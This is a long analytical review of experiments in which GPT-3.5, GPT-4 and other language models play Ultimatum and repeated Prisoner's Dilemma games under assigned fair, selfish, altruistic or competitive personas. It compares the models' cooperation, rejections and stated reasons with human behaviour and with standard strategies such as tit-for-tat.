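The average can hide this. For example, a group whose cooperation rates over five rounds are 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% has the same 40% average as a group whose rates are 10%, 60%, 50%, 45% and 35%. The first group starts with some trust and loses it as the end approaches, like most human groups. The second starts with almost none, then suddenly becomes cooperative after seeing the results of round one. These numbers are invented, but the second series has the main features of Guo's results.

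Guo suggests that the jump may occur because the model has no history to consider in round one. But only the prompts for later rounds include the reminder to review past choices, so the experiment cannot separate the model's response to what happened in round one from its response to the reminder.

### What the model did after each outcome

Guo also calculated how often a player cooperated after each possible result of the previous round. The table compares those rates with two fixed strategies, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov). *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) defines Pavlov as cooperating if the two players made the same choice in the previous round and defecting otherwise.

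| Previous round | GPT-3.5 with social preferences | GPT-3.5 without social preferences | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 38% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Player cooperated, other defected | 35% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Player defected, other cooperated | 37% | 26% | 100% | 0% |
| Both defected | 65% | 52% | 0% | 100% |

The model did not cooperate conditionally in the usual sense. It was most likely to cooperate after both players had defected, and it defected more than 60% of the time after both had cooperated. Tit-for-tat would always defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. Without social preferences, and averaging over the player's own previous move, the model was slightly less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had just defected.

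Win-stay, lose-shift explains the high cooperation rate after mutual defection but not the low rate after mutual cooperation. The more common choice in every row fits a modified rule in which the model repeats its last move after earning 3 points and switches after earning less, including the 2 points from mutual cooperation. This rule describes the model's tendencies better than either standard strategy, but only loosely. After mutual defection without social preferences, the model followed it just 52% of the time.

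These rates also help explain the jump in round two. Suppose 10% of players with social preferences cooperate in round one, independently of their partners. Both players would then defect in 81% of pairs. If 65% of the players in those pairs cooperate next, and everyone else follows the rates in the table, overall cooperation rises to about 60% in round two. The jump could therefore come from players tending to switch to cooperation after mutual defection, without any growth in trust.

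People usually respond to defection very differently from GPT-3.5. In the threshold strategies that Embrey and colleagues describe, a player never cooperates again once either player has defected. In the two easy versions of their experiment, 66% of choice sequences in people's first four-round game and 57% in their first eight-round game fitted such a strategy. These shares rose to 94% and 89% with experience. Newcomers do sometimes switch back and forth, so they differ from GPT-3.5 in degree.

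Even much longer experience doesn't make people play like GPT-3.5. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection in a game came earlier from day to day for about a week, and then its timing stabilized. According to Embrey and colleagues, about 40% of the participants kept cooperating until their partner defected, even when it cost them a significant amount.

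Guo cites an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which 70% of subjects played a strategy like win-stay, lose-shift. Even in that experiment, people cooperated only about 20% of the time after mutual defection, far below the model's 52% and 65%.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the same four rates in a tournament between later models from several companies and found different patterns. After a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, OpenAI's model cooperated 62.6% of the time, nearly twice GPT-3.5's rate. Another model cooperated only 9% to 16% of the time after any round in which either player defected. GPT-3.5's odd response to mutual defection is therefore not a reliable guide to how language models in general treat a partner.

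The instruction about social preferences had its largest effects after the player itself had defected. If the other player had cooperated, the instruction raised cooperation from 26% to 37%. Guo suggests that these players disliked taking advantage of their partner, which corresponds to the weight b in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. That explanation does not fully fit the other rows. The instruction raised cooperation even more after mutual defection, when neither player had taken advantage of the other, and it made no difference after mutual cooperation, when a player who disliked being ahead would have had good reason to keep cooperating.

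### Telling the model that defection pays more

Guo also mentions in the discussion section that GPT-3.5 almost always defected when the prompt stated that defecting would earn more in the current round than cooperating, whatever the other player chose. Guo does not give an exact rate.

With the payoffs in the main text, this hint adds no new information about the rules. A person who understands the dilemma already knows it and may still cooperate to build a reputation or out of concern for the other player. If GPT-3.5 had been cooperating for either reason, the hint should have had a limited effect.

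The simplest explanation is that much of the 34% to 40% cooperation came from the model's failure to compare the payoffs and see that defection was dominant, and that the hint supplied that comparison. This fits Guo's observation that GPT-3.5 struggled with the game, and the test questions would not have revealed the problem. The cooperation would then be poor evidence of altruism or of a plan to build a reputation.

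The hint may also have worked as advice, which a model could follow even if it already understood the payoffs. The prompt repeatedly tells the model to maximize its payoff, so a sentence about which choice earns more strongly implies that the model should defect. That sentence also directs attention to the current round, although the goal is to earn the most over all five. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns about a more obvious cue: a prompt calling defection "a great strategy" would probably produce heavily biased data.

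Telling GPT-3.5 that both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, which is also true, could help separate these explanations. Guo reports no such test. If this second hint made GPT-3.5 cooperate nearly all the time, the model would probably be following whichever fact the prompt emphasized. If it had little effect while the original hint still produced defection, the more likely explanation would be that the model had not compared the payoffs without the original hint.

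## GPT-4 told to be fair or selfish: Guo, December 2023

In December 2023, Guo replaced the GPT-3.5 experiment with one on gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Two copies of the model still played five rounds of each game against each other, but each copy now had a fair or selfish persona and wrote a brief reason before every choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of fair players cooperated in 99.4% of their choices and pairs of selfish players in 9.1%, although the fair and selfish prompts differed by only one phrase.

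### One phrase in an otherwise identical prompt

Guo gave each persona three features. Both had "payoff maximization" and "strategic thinking", while the third was "fairness concern" for one and "selfishness" for the other. Guo didn't define either of those last two terms, so the model had to infer what a fair or selfish person would do.

Every prompt also told the player twice to maximize its total payoff. For a selfish player, this mostly repeated the instruction to be selfish, while a fair player had to combine it with a concern for fairness.

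Every player had one of the two personas, so the experiment can measure the gap between them, but it cannot show whether "fairness concern" raised cooperation, "selfishness" lowered it, or both. Later experiments that gave GPT-4 no persona help answer that question.

Guo ran 100 games for each pairing of the fair and selfish personas. The Ultimatum Game had four pairings, because either persona could be the proposer or the responder. The Prisoner's Dilemma had three (two fair players, two selfish players, and one of each). The games produced 2,000 offers in the Ultimatum Game and 3,000 choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

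Players did not know their partner's persona, so in round one of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fair player received the same prompt whether its partner was fair or selfish, except for its own number (player 1 or player 2). If fair players later behaved differently with selfish partners, they must have been responding to what those partners did.

The prompts also included the number of rounds left, which was zero in round five, and, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fact that the two players chose simultaneously. Both details matter for judging the model's reasons.

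### Offers of 40 and 30 dollars

Proposers told to be fair offered about 40 of the 100 dollars on average, and those told to be selfish offered about 30. The fair average matches the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found among people. Even the selfish proposers offered far more than the one dollar that backward induction predicts.

A proposer told to be fair may seem less than fair if it keeps 60 dollars. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each dollar that a proposer gives up while ahead costs one dollar and narrows the gap between the players by two. If 2b is greater than 1, giving is worthwhile for its own sake, and the proposer should keep giving until the split is equal. A proposer with a smaller b should offer less than half, and only as much as is worth paying to reduce the risk of rejection.

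An average offer of 40 dollars fits a player who cares somewhat about fairness, wants money and worries about rejection, which is roughly what the prompt described. It also fits a model trained on reports that people usually offer about 40%. It would fit a strong dislike of getting more than the other player only if many equal splits were mixed with much lower offers. The average alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

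### When responders refused

Responders rejected between 3 and 89 of the 500 offers in each pairing (0.6% to 17.8%). The rate was highest when fair responders faced selfish proposers, because the proposers made low offers and fair responders were the most likely to object to them. Rejections in that pairing cost the two players an average of $89 of the $500 available per game, compared with $155 to $214 in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

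Only the upper end of GPT-4's range of rejection rates is close to the human average of 16%. A closer comparison is with people who kept the same opponent in Slembeck's experiment, who rejected nearly 38% of offers, according to the figure Guo cites. GPT-4 rejected a much smaller share in all four pairings.

Rejections peaked in round three. If a responder refuses 20 dollars in round one in the hope of better offers later, each of the four remaining offers must rise by more than 5 dollars to make up for the loss. After a refusal in round three, the two remaining offers must each rise by more than 10 dollars, and after one in round four, the last offer must rise by more than 20. A responder who refuses in round five can't recover the money because no offers remain.

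On this arithmetic alone, a responder should refuse in round one, but by then it has seen only one offer and does not know whether the proposer will keep making low ones. By round three it has seen a pattern and still has two rounds in which a refusal might help, so rejections could plausibly peak there as the responder balances learning about its partner against influencing it. The decline after round three fits this explanation. GPT-3.5 with social preferences fits it less well, because it rejected more offers as the game went on. Proposers may also have raised their offers after being refused, which would reduce later rejections even if responders ignored the number of rounds left.

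Guo also fitted a logit, an equation that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here rejection, from factors including the amount offered, the round and the players' personas. The table uses the logit's estimates for round three with a selfish proposer. The last column multiplies the money the proposer would keep by the probability of acceptance.

| Offer | Responder | Probability of rejection | Proposer's average earnings |
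|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars | Fair | about 65% | 80 × 0.35 = 28 dollars |
| 30 dollars | Fair | about 15% | 70 × 0.85 = 59.50 dollars |
| 20 dollars | Selfish | about 13% | 80 × 0.87 = 69.60 dollars |

A logit works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. When the offer is 20 dollars, the odds that a fair responder rejects are 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. At 30 dollars they are 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. Raising the offer by ten dollars therefore divides the odds by about ten. A logit of this kind multiplies the odds by the same factor for every extra dollar, so each dollar lowers them by about a fifth.

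The responder is equally likely to accept or reject an offer of about 23 dollars. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder would switch from rejecting to accepting at that offer if a, the dislike of getting less than the other player, were slightly above 0.4. This is close to Nunnari and Pozzi's human average of 0.467. However, a responder in round three may also reject an offer in order to influence the last two, so the estimate does not measure dislike of inequality alone.

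Giving the responder a fair persona instead of a selfish one affected rejection about as much as lowering the offer by ten dollars. A fair responder offered 30 dollars was about as likely to reject it as a selfish responder offered 20. Responders could not see the proposer's persona, so any effect of that persona in the equation must come from the offers a responder had already received.

These probabilities also help to interpret the selfish proposers' offers. Raising an offer from 20 to 30 dollars gains the proposer 31.50 dollars on average against a fair responder, but at most 40 cents against a selfish one, because a proposer who offers 30 keeps at most 70. A proposer who does not know the responder's persona should therefore prefer 30 to 20, even if only money matters. Offering 40 would bring at most 60 dollars, which is hardly more than offering 30 brings against a fair responder and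 less than offering 30 brings against a selfish one.

Selfish proposers offered about 30 dollars on average, which was thus close to the best choice against these responders. GPT-4 may have predicted which offers the responders would refuse, or it may just have associated the word "selfish" with an unequal but familiar split such as 70–30. The proposers' reasons would help distinguish these explanations only if they included estimates of how likely each offer was to be refused.

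### What one selfish player does to cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two fair players almost always cooperated, and one selfish player was enough to end most of the cooperation.

| Pairing | Cooperation rate | Cooperative choices out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and fair | 99.4% | 994 |
| Fair and selfish | 18.9% | 189 |
| Selfish and selfish | 9.1% | 91 |

Fair players could not have treated selfish partners differently in round one, because they did not know the partner's persona. The pairs of fair players defected only six times in the whole experiment, so at least 194 of those 200 players cooperated in round one. Fair players with selfish partners received the same first prompt and should have cooperated about as often. That accounts for nearly 100 of the 189 cooperative choices in the mixed pairs (the middle row). The other 90 or so are spread across 900 choices, a rate of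 about 10%.

As with GPT-3.5, Guo calculated how each persona responded to the four possible results of the previous round. Fair players tended towards tit-for-tat, since they were more likely to cooperate after the other player had cooperated. Selfish players who had just earned 300 dollars by defecting against a cooperator tended to defect again.

Two fair players rarely defected against each other, so nearly all the evidence of how fair players respond to defection comes from pairs of one fair and one selfish player. The selfish players seldom cooperated again after defecting, so it is hard to tell whether fair players would have gone back to cooperating, as in tit-for-tat, or kept defecting, as in grim trigger.

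In the fifth and final round, Guo counted 207 cooperative choices across all three pairings. At least 194 came from pairs of fair players, so at most 13 came from the 400 players in the other two pairings. Fair players therefore cooperated at least 97% of the time with fair partners and at most 13% of the time with selfish ones. Their persona was the same in both cases and only the record of earlier play differed, so GPT-4 was clearly using that record. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had been most likely to cooperate after mutual defection.

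A simplified version of these strategies shows why a persona called "fair" can also earn more money. Suppose that fair players follow tit-for-tat exactly and that selfish players always defect:

| | Fair partner | Selfish partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair player earns** | 1,000 dollars | 400 dollars |
| **Selfish player earns** | 700 dollars | 500 dollars |

A selfish player earns more than its fair partner but 300 dollars less than it could have earned by being fair too. If the chance of meeting a fair partner is above one in four, the fair strategy earns more on average. The instructions to maximize total payoff and to be fair therefore lead to the same moves for most of the game. They conflict in round five, when defecting against a cooperator earns another 100 dollars without reducing later earnings.

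*FAIRGAME* (2025) found a similar pattern when it assigned cooperative or selfish personalities to newer models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large) in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In mixed pairs, selfish players exploited cooperative ones.

Human cooperation starts near 50% and falls to about 20%, a pattern that neither of the extreme pairings in Guo's experiment resembles. Two fair GPT-4 players showed almost no decline at the end, and two selfish players cooperated little from the start. Average cooperation across the three pairings is 42%, which is within the human range and close to the result for GPT-3.5. But that average depends on how many fair and selfish players the researcher includes, so it could change without any change in how the model plays.

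### The model's reasons for cooperating

Guo had suggested in the May paper that models be asked to explain their choices. The December prompts asked for an explanation in every round, and GPT-4 then sorted the explanations into categories. More than 95% of the explanations for early cooperation mentioned reputation, such as the hope that cooperating now would encourage the partner to cooperate later. Fewer than 20% mentioned altruism, and an explanation could mention both.

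These figures suggest that the fair players cooperated mostly for their own benefit. However, the prompt asked for strategic thinking and payoff maximization, so the model may have repeated the language of its instructions. The figures also don't show whether the model's written reasons caused its choices.

Reputation cannot explain cooperation in round five, so Guo also examined the reasons GPT-4 gave for its 207 cooperative choices in that round. In one, GPT-4 wrote that cooperation had become the norm and that defecting could bring a higher immediate payoff. It still cooperated, because "the other player may predict this and defect as well".

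Guo looked for three errors of judgement in these reasons:

- The player thinks that its own defection may lead the other player to defect in the same round.
- The player thinks that mutual defection is a risk.
- The player fears retaliation after the game has ended.

Roughly 165 of the 207 explanations (about 80%) contained at least one of these errors. Guo concluded that errors of judgement were a significant reason for cooperation in the last round, even though a fair persona might seem enough to explain it.

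Fear of retaliation is clearly a mistake, since the prompt stated that no rounds remained. Fear of mutual defection is harder to classify. Guo calls it an error because defection is the dominant strategy, so the fear gives a player no reason to cooperate. But mutual defection is still possible, and a player can correctly write that it would be a bad result while being wrong to think that cooperating protects against it.

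A coder who follows Guo's definition literally could count both the true statement and the mistaken inference as errors. Guo reports only the share of explanations with at least one of the three errors, so we can't tell how far the 80% would fall if fear of mutual defection counted only when the player used it as a reason to cooperate.

Arguably, the first error is not always an error. If two players are copies of the same program with the same instructions, they will tend to make the same choice, even though neither choice causes the other. Let q be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as you. Cooperating earns 200q dollars on average and defecting earns 100q + 300(1 − q), so cooperating earns more when q is above 3/4. Some decision theorists think a player should reason this way about a copy of itself. Others reply that the partner's choice is already settled or out of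 your control, so you should still defect.

Two fair GPT-4 players did make the same choice nearly every time. But Guo's prompts did not tell them that the partner was a copy, and asked each to pretend to be a human playing against "another player". A player therefore had little basis for treating its own choice as evidence about the partner's, so Guo's label is reasonable for this experiment. In the forum post *gpt 4 aligning with acasual decision theory when instructed*, the prompt did tell GPT-4 that another instance of it would choose for the second player. GPT-4 defected when the payoffs made defection better for it even if both instances chose alike.

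GPT-4 coded its own explanations, which adds another uncertainty. If it made an error about simultaneous choice while playing, it may have missed the same error when coding the explanation. It may also have marked errors where there were none because it was instructed to look for them.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, compared how GPT-4o and three people each judged 162 samples from Ultimatum Games between language models. They judged whether the player's reasoning fitted its move and its assigned persona. The average correlation between GPT-4o and the people was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was highest, at 0.52, for whether a proposer's reasoning matched its offer, and was 0.03 for whether a responder's reasoning matched its persona.

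GPT-4o often approved incoherent reasoning when the final decision looked appropriate. The human judges did not always agree with each other either, especially about personas. Guo's categories are more concrete, and a fear of retaliation should be easier to recognise than whether an argument sounds fair. Even so, the 80% figure would be much more convincing if people had also coded the 207 short explanations, which would take little work.

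A mistaken reason for cooperating also doesn't make cooperation the wrong choice for a fair player. The inequity-averse player in the earlier example, with a = b = 0.6, should cooperate if the partner is at least 78% likely to do so. After four rounds of mutual cooperation, a fair player could reasonably be that confident, and fair partners did cooperate at least 97% of the time. Such a player would be right to cooperate even if no more rounds followed.

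GPT-4 could therefore have made a suitable choice for a fair person while giving a poor argument for it. Researchers could test how much the errors mattered by adding a sentence in round five explaining that the partner cannot see or respond to the choice. If cooperation then fell sharply, the errors were probably important. If fair players kept cooperating, fairness or the habit of cooperating would better explain their choices.

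### How dependable the personas are

The effect of a persona phrase varies between models. Yadav and colleagues told players in a bargaining game to be greedy, fair or selfless. The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide the same 10 dollars, and they received nothing if they failed. Rejecting an offer before the last round was therefore less costly than in Guo's game, where a rejection destroyed that round's 100 dollars.

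The models nearly always chose a strategy whose label matched their persona. Greedy proposers opened with a strategy labelled greedy in 896 of 899 games. But in the main experiment they ended up with 60% to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% or more that Yadav and colleagues expected. The persona had a more modest effect on the amounts than on the labels.

Newer models varied even more in a smaller test with ten games per condition. When both players were greedy, GPT-5.2 proposers kept 47% to 48%. Greedy Claude Opus 4.8 proposers offered equal splits to fair or greedy responders but kept 89% to 90% when paired with selfless ones. Guo's selfish proposers kept about 70%, so the word "selfishness" apparently moved GPT-4 further from an equal split than "greedy" moved GPT-5.2, although the different rules make this comparison rough. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models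 to be cooperative weakens extreme personas, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

The format of a persona can matter as much as its meaning. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximizing player in a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 then played 30 ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each format. They cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph.

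The same change of format produced a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have suggested that the format was unimportant. By contrast, changing how the prompt presented the game's history usually moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by less than 10 points.

Guo wrote both personas as short lists of features separated by commas, so a difference in format cannot explain the 90-point gap between fair pairs and selfish pairs. Describing each persona in a paragraph instead might produce a larger or smaller gap, but Guo tested only one format in one model, so the size of that difference is unknown.

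### What changed between May and December

GPT-4 played more coherently than GPT-3.5. It rejected fewer offers, and its cooperation depended on its partner's behaviour in an understandable way. This fits Guo's prediction in May that GPT-4 would be more suitable for strategic games, but most of the experiment changed along with the model, so the model may not be the cause.

| | May 2023 | December 2023 |
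|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4-1106-preview |
| Third feature of the persona | "Social preferences" or none | "Fairness concern" or "selfishness" |
| Partners | Always the same persona | Same or different personas |
| Written reason before a choice | No | Yes |
| Names of the choices in the dilemma | A and B | Cooperate and defect |
| Payoffs in the dilemma | 0 to 3 points | 0 to 300 dollars |
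| Help with the dilemma | Test questions and advice about strategy | A request to read and remember the payoffs |
| Offers rejected | 31% and 43% | 0.6% to 17.8% |
| Cooperation in the dilemma | 40% and 34% | 99.4%, 18.9% and 9.1% |

Several of these changes could have made cooperation more consistent. Writing a reason gave GPT-4 a chance to compare the options before choosing, which GPT-3.5 mostly lacked. A model told to be fair may also have found it easier to match that role to an option labeled "cooperate" than to one labeled "A". "Fairness concern" is also more specific than "social preferences".

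The payoffs had the same proportions in both main texts, so they probably mattered less. The May appendix gives a zero for mutual defection, which may be a typing error, but if the experiment used that zero, the payoffs could have mattered more.

GPT-4 is a better model than GPT-3.5 but may share one of its weaknesses. The effect of Guo's hint about defection suggested that GPT-3.5 did not compare the payoffs properly by itself, and many of GPT-4's explanations in round five also did not make that comparison correctly. Guo did not give GPT-4 the hint, so we don't know whether the hint would have changed the fair players' choices.

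To separate the causes, a researcher would need to give GPT-4 the May prompts and GPT-3.5 the December prompts, then change the persona, the written reason and the names of the choices one at a time. Researchers can no longer do this with the original GPT-4 version, gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists with a shutdown date of 26 March 2026.

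## Assigned personalities against fixed opponents: Phelps and Russell, 2023 to 2025

Guo gave GPT-4 a fair or selfish persona and had it play against another copy of itself. Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 longer character descriptions and had it play against simple programs, which let them check whether a character responds to its partner. They built on a method from Horton's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). Horton stated a preference to GPT-3 in one sentence and observed how it divided money.

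### A preference in one sentence

Economists often imagine a person with given resources, information and preferences, called *homo economicus*, and deduce what that person would do. Horton proposed using a language model in the same way and called it *homo silicus*. The researcher writes the preference into the prompt and observes the model's choice instead of deducing it. Horton compares this to telling a laboratory subject on a card that each widget costs them 15 tokens to make. The subject then trades as if that were true.

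Horton tested the idea on games from a 2002 study by Charness and Rabin, in which one person chooses between two divisions of money and the other has no say. Some prompts began with "You only care about fairness between players", some with "You only care about the total payoff of both players", and some with "You only care about your own payoff". Others included no preference.

In one game, the chooser got 400 either way and decided whether the other person got 400 or 750. About 31% of Charness and Rabin's subjects chose the equal split. The most capable model tested, text-davinci-003, chose the equal split when told to care about fairness and the larger total when told to care about the total. It also chose the larger total when told to care only about its own payoff, although that instruction favoured neither option. It did the same when the prompt stated no preference, so the same tendency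 may explain its choice under the selfish instruction.

In another game, the chooser could take 200 and leave the other person 800, or leave both with nothing. Those are the payoffs from accepting or refusing a 20% offer in the Ultimatum Game. A player who cared only about equality would leave both with nothing, but text-davinci-003 took the 200 even when told to care only about fairness. Every human subject also took the 200, although most people refuse such offers in the Ultimatum Game. This is probably because nobody had proposed the split, so refusing it would not have punished anyone for being unkind.

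Three weaker GPT-3 models almost always chose the option called "Left", whatever the stated preference. "Left" was the selfish option, but Horton notes that the order of the options may explain the choice.

People's choices differed in most of these games, but the model's choices varied in this way only when Horton gave it different preferences. A population of about 15% fair, 32% total-maximizing and 52% selfish players came closest to the human choices. Horton also asked text-davinci-003 what share of the original subjects had chosen "Left" in four of the games. Its answers were 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, while the true figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%, so it was not simply reproducing the published results.

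### Five roles and four opponents

Only one player makes a choice in Horton's games, so the games cannot show how a persona affects the response to another player. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested this effect with a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They used five roles and wrote three descriptions of each, so that no result would depend on a single description.

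| Role | One description | The other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | "a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork" | A diplomatic negotiator, a community organizer |
| Competitive | "a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain" | A fiercely competitive athlete, an ambitious entrepreneur |
| Altruistic | "a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others" | A compassionate social worker, a devoted environmentalist |
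| Selfish | "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success above all else" | A shrewd businessperson, a calculating politician |
| Control | "a participant in a psychology experiment" | "a helpful assistant", no description |

A draft that Phelps and Russell (2024) posted under the same title includes the rest of the prompt. The prompt presents the game as a choice between two investment projects, with a partner waiting in the next room. Mutual cooperation pays each player 5 dollars and mutual defection pays each 3. If only one player defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets nothing. The prompt tells the player to earn as much money as possible, but also to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier". An altruistic player's instructions could therefore conflict, much like those of Guo's fair players.

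The opponent was one of four fixed programs. One always cooperated and one always defected. The other two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection.

Phelps and Russell also randomly varied details that should not matter, such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun, the names of the projects and the order in which the prompt described them. About half the players had to explain each choice. Each of the 15 descriptions appeared with 30 random combinations of these details, making 450 simulated players. Every player played each of the four opponents three times on each of three versions of GPT-3.5 at each of two temperatures (0.1 and 0.6), for a total of 450 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 32,400 games. Temperature had no significant effect.

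### What a scripted opponent reveals

When two copies of a model play each other, the partner's behaviour also depends on the model. Two players with a selfish persona mostly defect against each other, so their low cooperation could come from the persona or from the partner's moves. A scripted opponent lets the researcher separate these causes by giving selfish and altruistic players the same partner, or by keeping the persona the same and changing the partner.

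It also lets us calculate how well a player could have done:

| Opponent | Player always cooperates | Player always defects | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 dollars | 42 dollars | 42 dollars |
| Always defects | 0 dollars | 18 dollars | 18 dollars |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | 30 dollars | 22 dollars | 32 dollars |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | 25 dollars | 18 dollars | 27 dollars |

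A purely selfish player who knew the opponent's rule would cooperate with either tit-for-tat opponent for five rounds and defect in the sixth, and would defect in every round against the other two. In the experiment, the player had to infer the rule from the opponent's moves. It could tell tit-for-tat from constant cooperation only by defecting at least once and seeing how the opponent responded.

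### Average cooperation

Phelps and Russell had already reported a smaller version of the experiment in *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (2023). It used a "mixed" role, such as a manager balancing the needs of a team and an organization, instead of the published study's cooperative role. It ran 30 games for each description and opponent, without the random variations in format.

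| Role | Cooperation, 2023 preprint | Cooperation, 2025 paper | Share given away in a one-shot division, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90% | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | not tested | 62% | 38% |
| Mixed | 52% | not tested | not tested |
| Control | 53% | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 15% | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 14% | 34% | 3% |

The roles came in the expected order in both versions, but the gap between altruistic and competitive players shrank from 76 percentage points to 33. Part of the original gap may have depended on the wording and format. For example, the preprint always called cooperation "project green", a name that might attract a devoted environmentalist for reasons unrelated to the partner.

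About 10% of the games in the 2025 paper are missing from the averages because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. About 4% of games were missing for cooperative players and 14% for competitive ones. The missing games don't undermine the main result. Even if competitive players had cooperated in every round of their missing games, their average cooperation rate would have risen only to 43%, while the rate for cooperative players could not have fallen below 59%.

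The last column comes from a dictator game, in which the player alone decides how much money to give away. Phelps and Russell predicted more cooperation in repeated games than in one-shot games, and they count the difference between the last two columns as support. But the two games differ in more than the number of rounds, because giving away money is not the same as cooperating in a dilemma. A fair test would need a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

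### Which roles responded to their partner

The 2025 paper gives odds ratios instead of average cooperation rates for each opponent. The table below shows how many times higher the odds of cooperation were with an opponent that always cooperated than with one that always defected. A value of 1 means the opponent made no difference. With a value of 4, for example, a model that cooperated 40% of the time with the defector would cooperate about 73% of the time with the cooperator.

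| Role | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Control | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Altruistic | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Selfish | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Cooperative players responded most strongly to their opponent in all three versions, and the difference was significant each time. Competitive players responded least to these two opponents, and none of their differences met Phelps and Russell's strict threshold (p < 0.0001). This fits the role, because a player who only wants to finish ahead can defect throughout and never fall behind.

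Altruistic players were supposed to keep cooperating with a defector. Only the November version did this reliably, cooperating at least 75% of the time against every opponent. In the two earlier versions, altruistic players cooperated significantly less with defectors, as conditional cooperators would.

Selfish players largely failed to exploit a constant cooperator. That opponent never retaliates, so each act of cooperation cost them 2 dollars. In the March and June versions, they cooperated more with it than with a constant defector. Phelps and Russell had predicted that selfish players would cooperate minimally whatever the partner did, and count the prediction as wrong. Against tit-for-tat opponents, however, a clever selfish player should cooperate in the first five rounds, so cooperating with them is not a failure to play the role.

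A player using tit-for-tat would cooperate in three of six rounds against an opponent that defects first and then plays tit-for-tat, because the two would take turns defecting. It would cooperate in only one round against a constant defector. GPT-3.5's cooperation rates did not differ significantly between these two opponents in any role or version. Phelps and Russell describe the cooperative players as more forgiving of constant defectors than expected. But those players also failed to reward an opponent that returned their cooperation, so they responded to their partner differently from a tit-for-tat player.

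### The reversed pattern in the preprint

In the 2023 preprint, several kinds of player responded to their partner in the wrong direction. It reports the full cooperation rates:

| Player | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 88% | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| Mixed | 39% | 39% | 65% | 65% |
| Selfish | 0% | 0% | 30% | 29% |
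| Competitive | 0% | 0% | 28% | 29% |
| Control: psychology participant | 93% | 92% | 28% | 32% |
| Control: helpful assistant | 44% | 43% | 59% | 59% |
| Control: no description | 43% | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Here the altruistic players kept cooperating with a defector, and the selfish ones defected in every round against a constant cooperator, earning the maximum 42 dollars. But the selfish players also cooperated in nearly two of six rounds with a partner that always defected, which is hard to describe as selfish. Cooperating in two rounds lowers a player's total from 18 dollars to 12 and raises the partner's from 18 to 26.

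The preprint summarizes this as more cooperation with defectors and less with cooperators. The selfish and competitive rows suggest a narrower description. Selfish players never cooperated with the tit-for-tat opponent that opens with cooperation, so it cooperated once and then defected five times. They cooperated 29% of the time with the constant defector. The two opponents' moves differed only in round one, so the opponent's first move must have caused the difference in cooperation. GPT-3.5 seems to have chosen a course of play after that move and responded little to later ones.

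The reversal mostly disappeared in the 2025 version of the paper, but the cause is unclear because so much changed from the 2023 version. The later experiment used several versions of the model, varied the names and order of the projects, and requested explanations from about half the players. In the sample games, the later prompt also includes both players' earnings after each round, while the earlier one includes only the partner's choice. Including the earnings might make it easier for a model to infer that cooperating with a defector earns nothing.

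### What following a role shows about the model

GPT-3.5 can defect when playing a ruthless trader without having any tendency towards ruthlessness, especially since the prompt told it to stay consistent with the role. Similarly, a laboratory subject who trades according to the cost on a card has understood the instruction and agreed to follow it, but the trades don't show what it would really cost the subject to make a widget.

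The model still had to work out what a philanthropist or a trader would choose, because the role descriptions never mentioned the payoffs and the project names did not reveal which one was cooperation. The result also matters in practice, because anyone who builds an automated negotiator on such a model can use one sentence to change how it treats others.

Phelps and Russell, like *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, separate the model from its character. A model's own tendencies are easier to see when different models play the same role. All three versions received the same descriptions, but only the November version kept to the altruistic role against defectors. Phelps and Russell attribute this to additional training on human feedback. That is plausible, but they compared finished versions, so they could not isolate the effect of that training.

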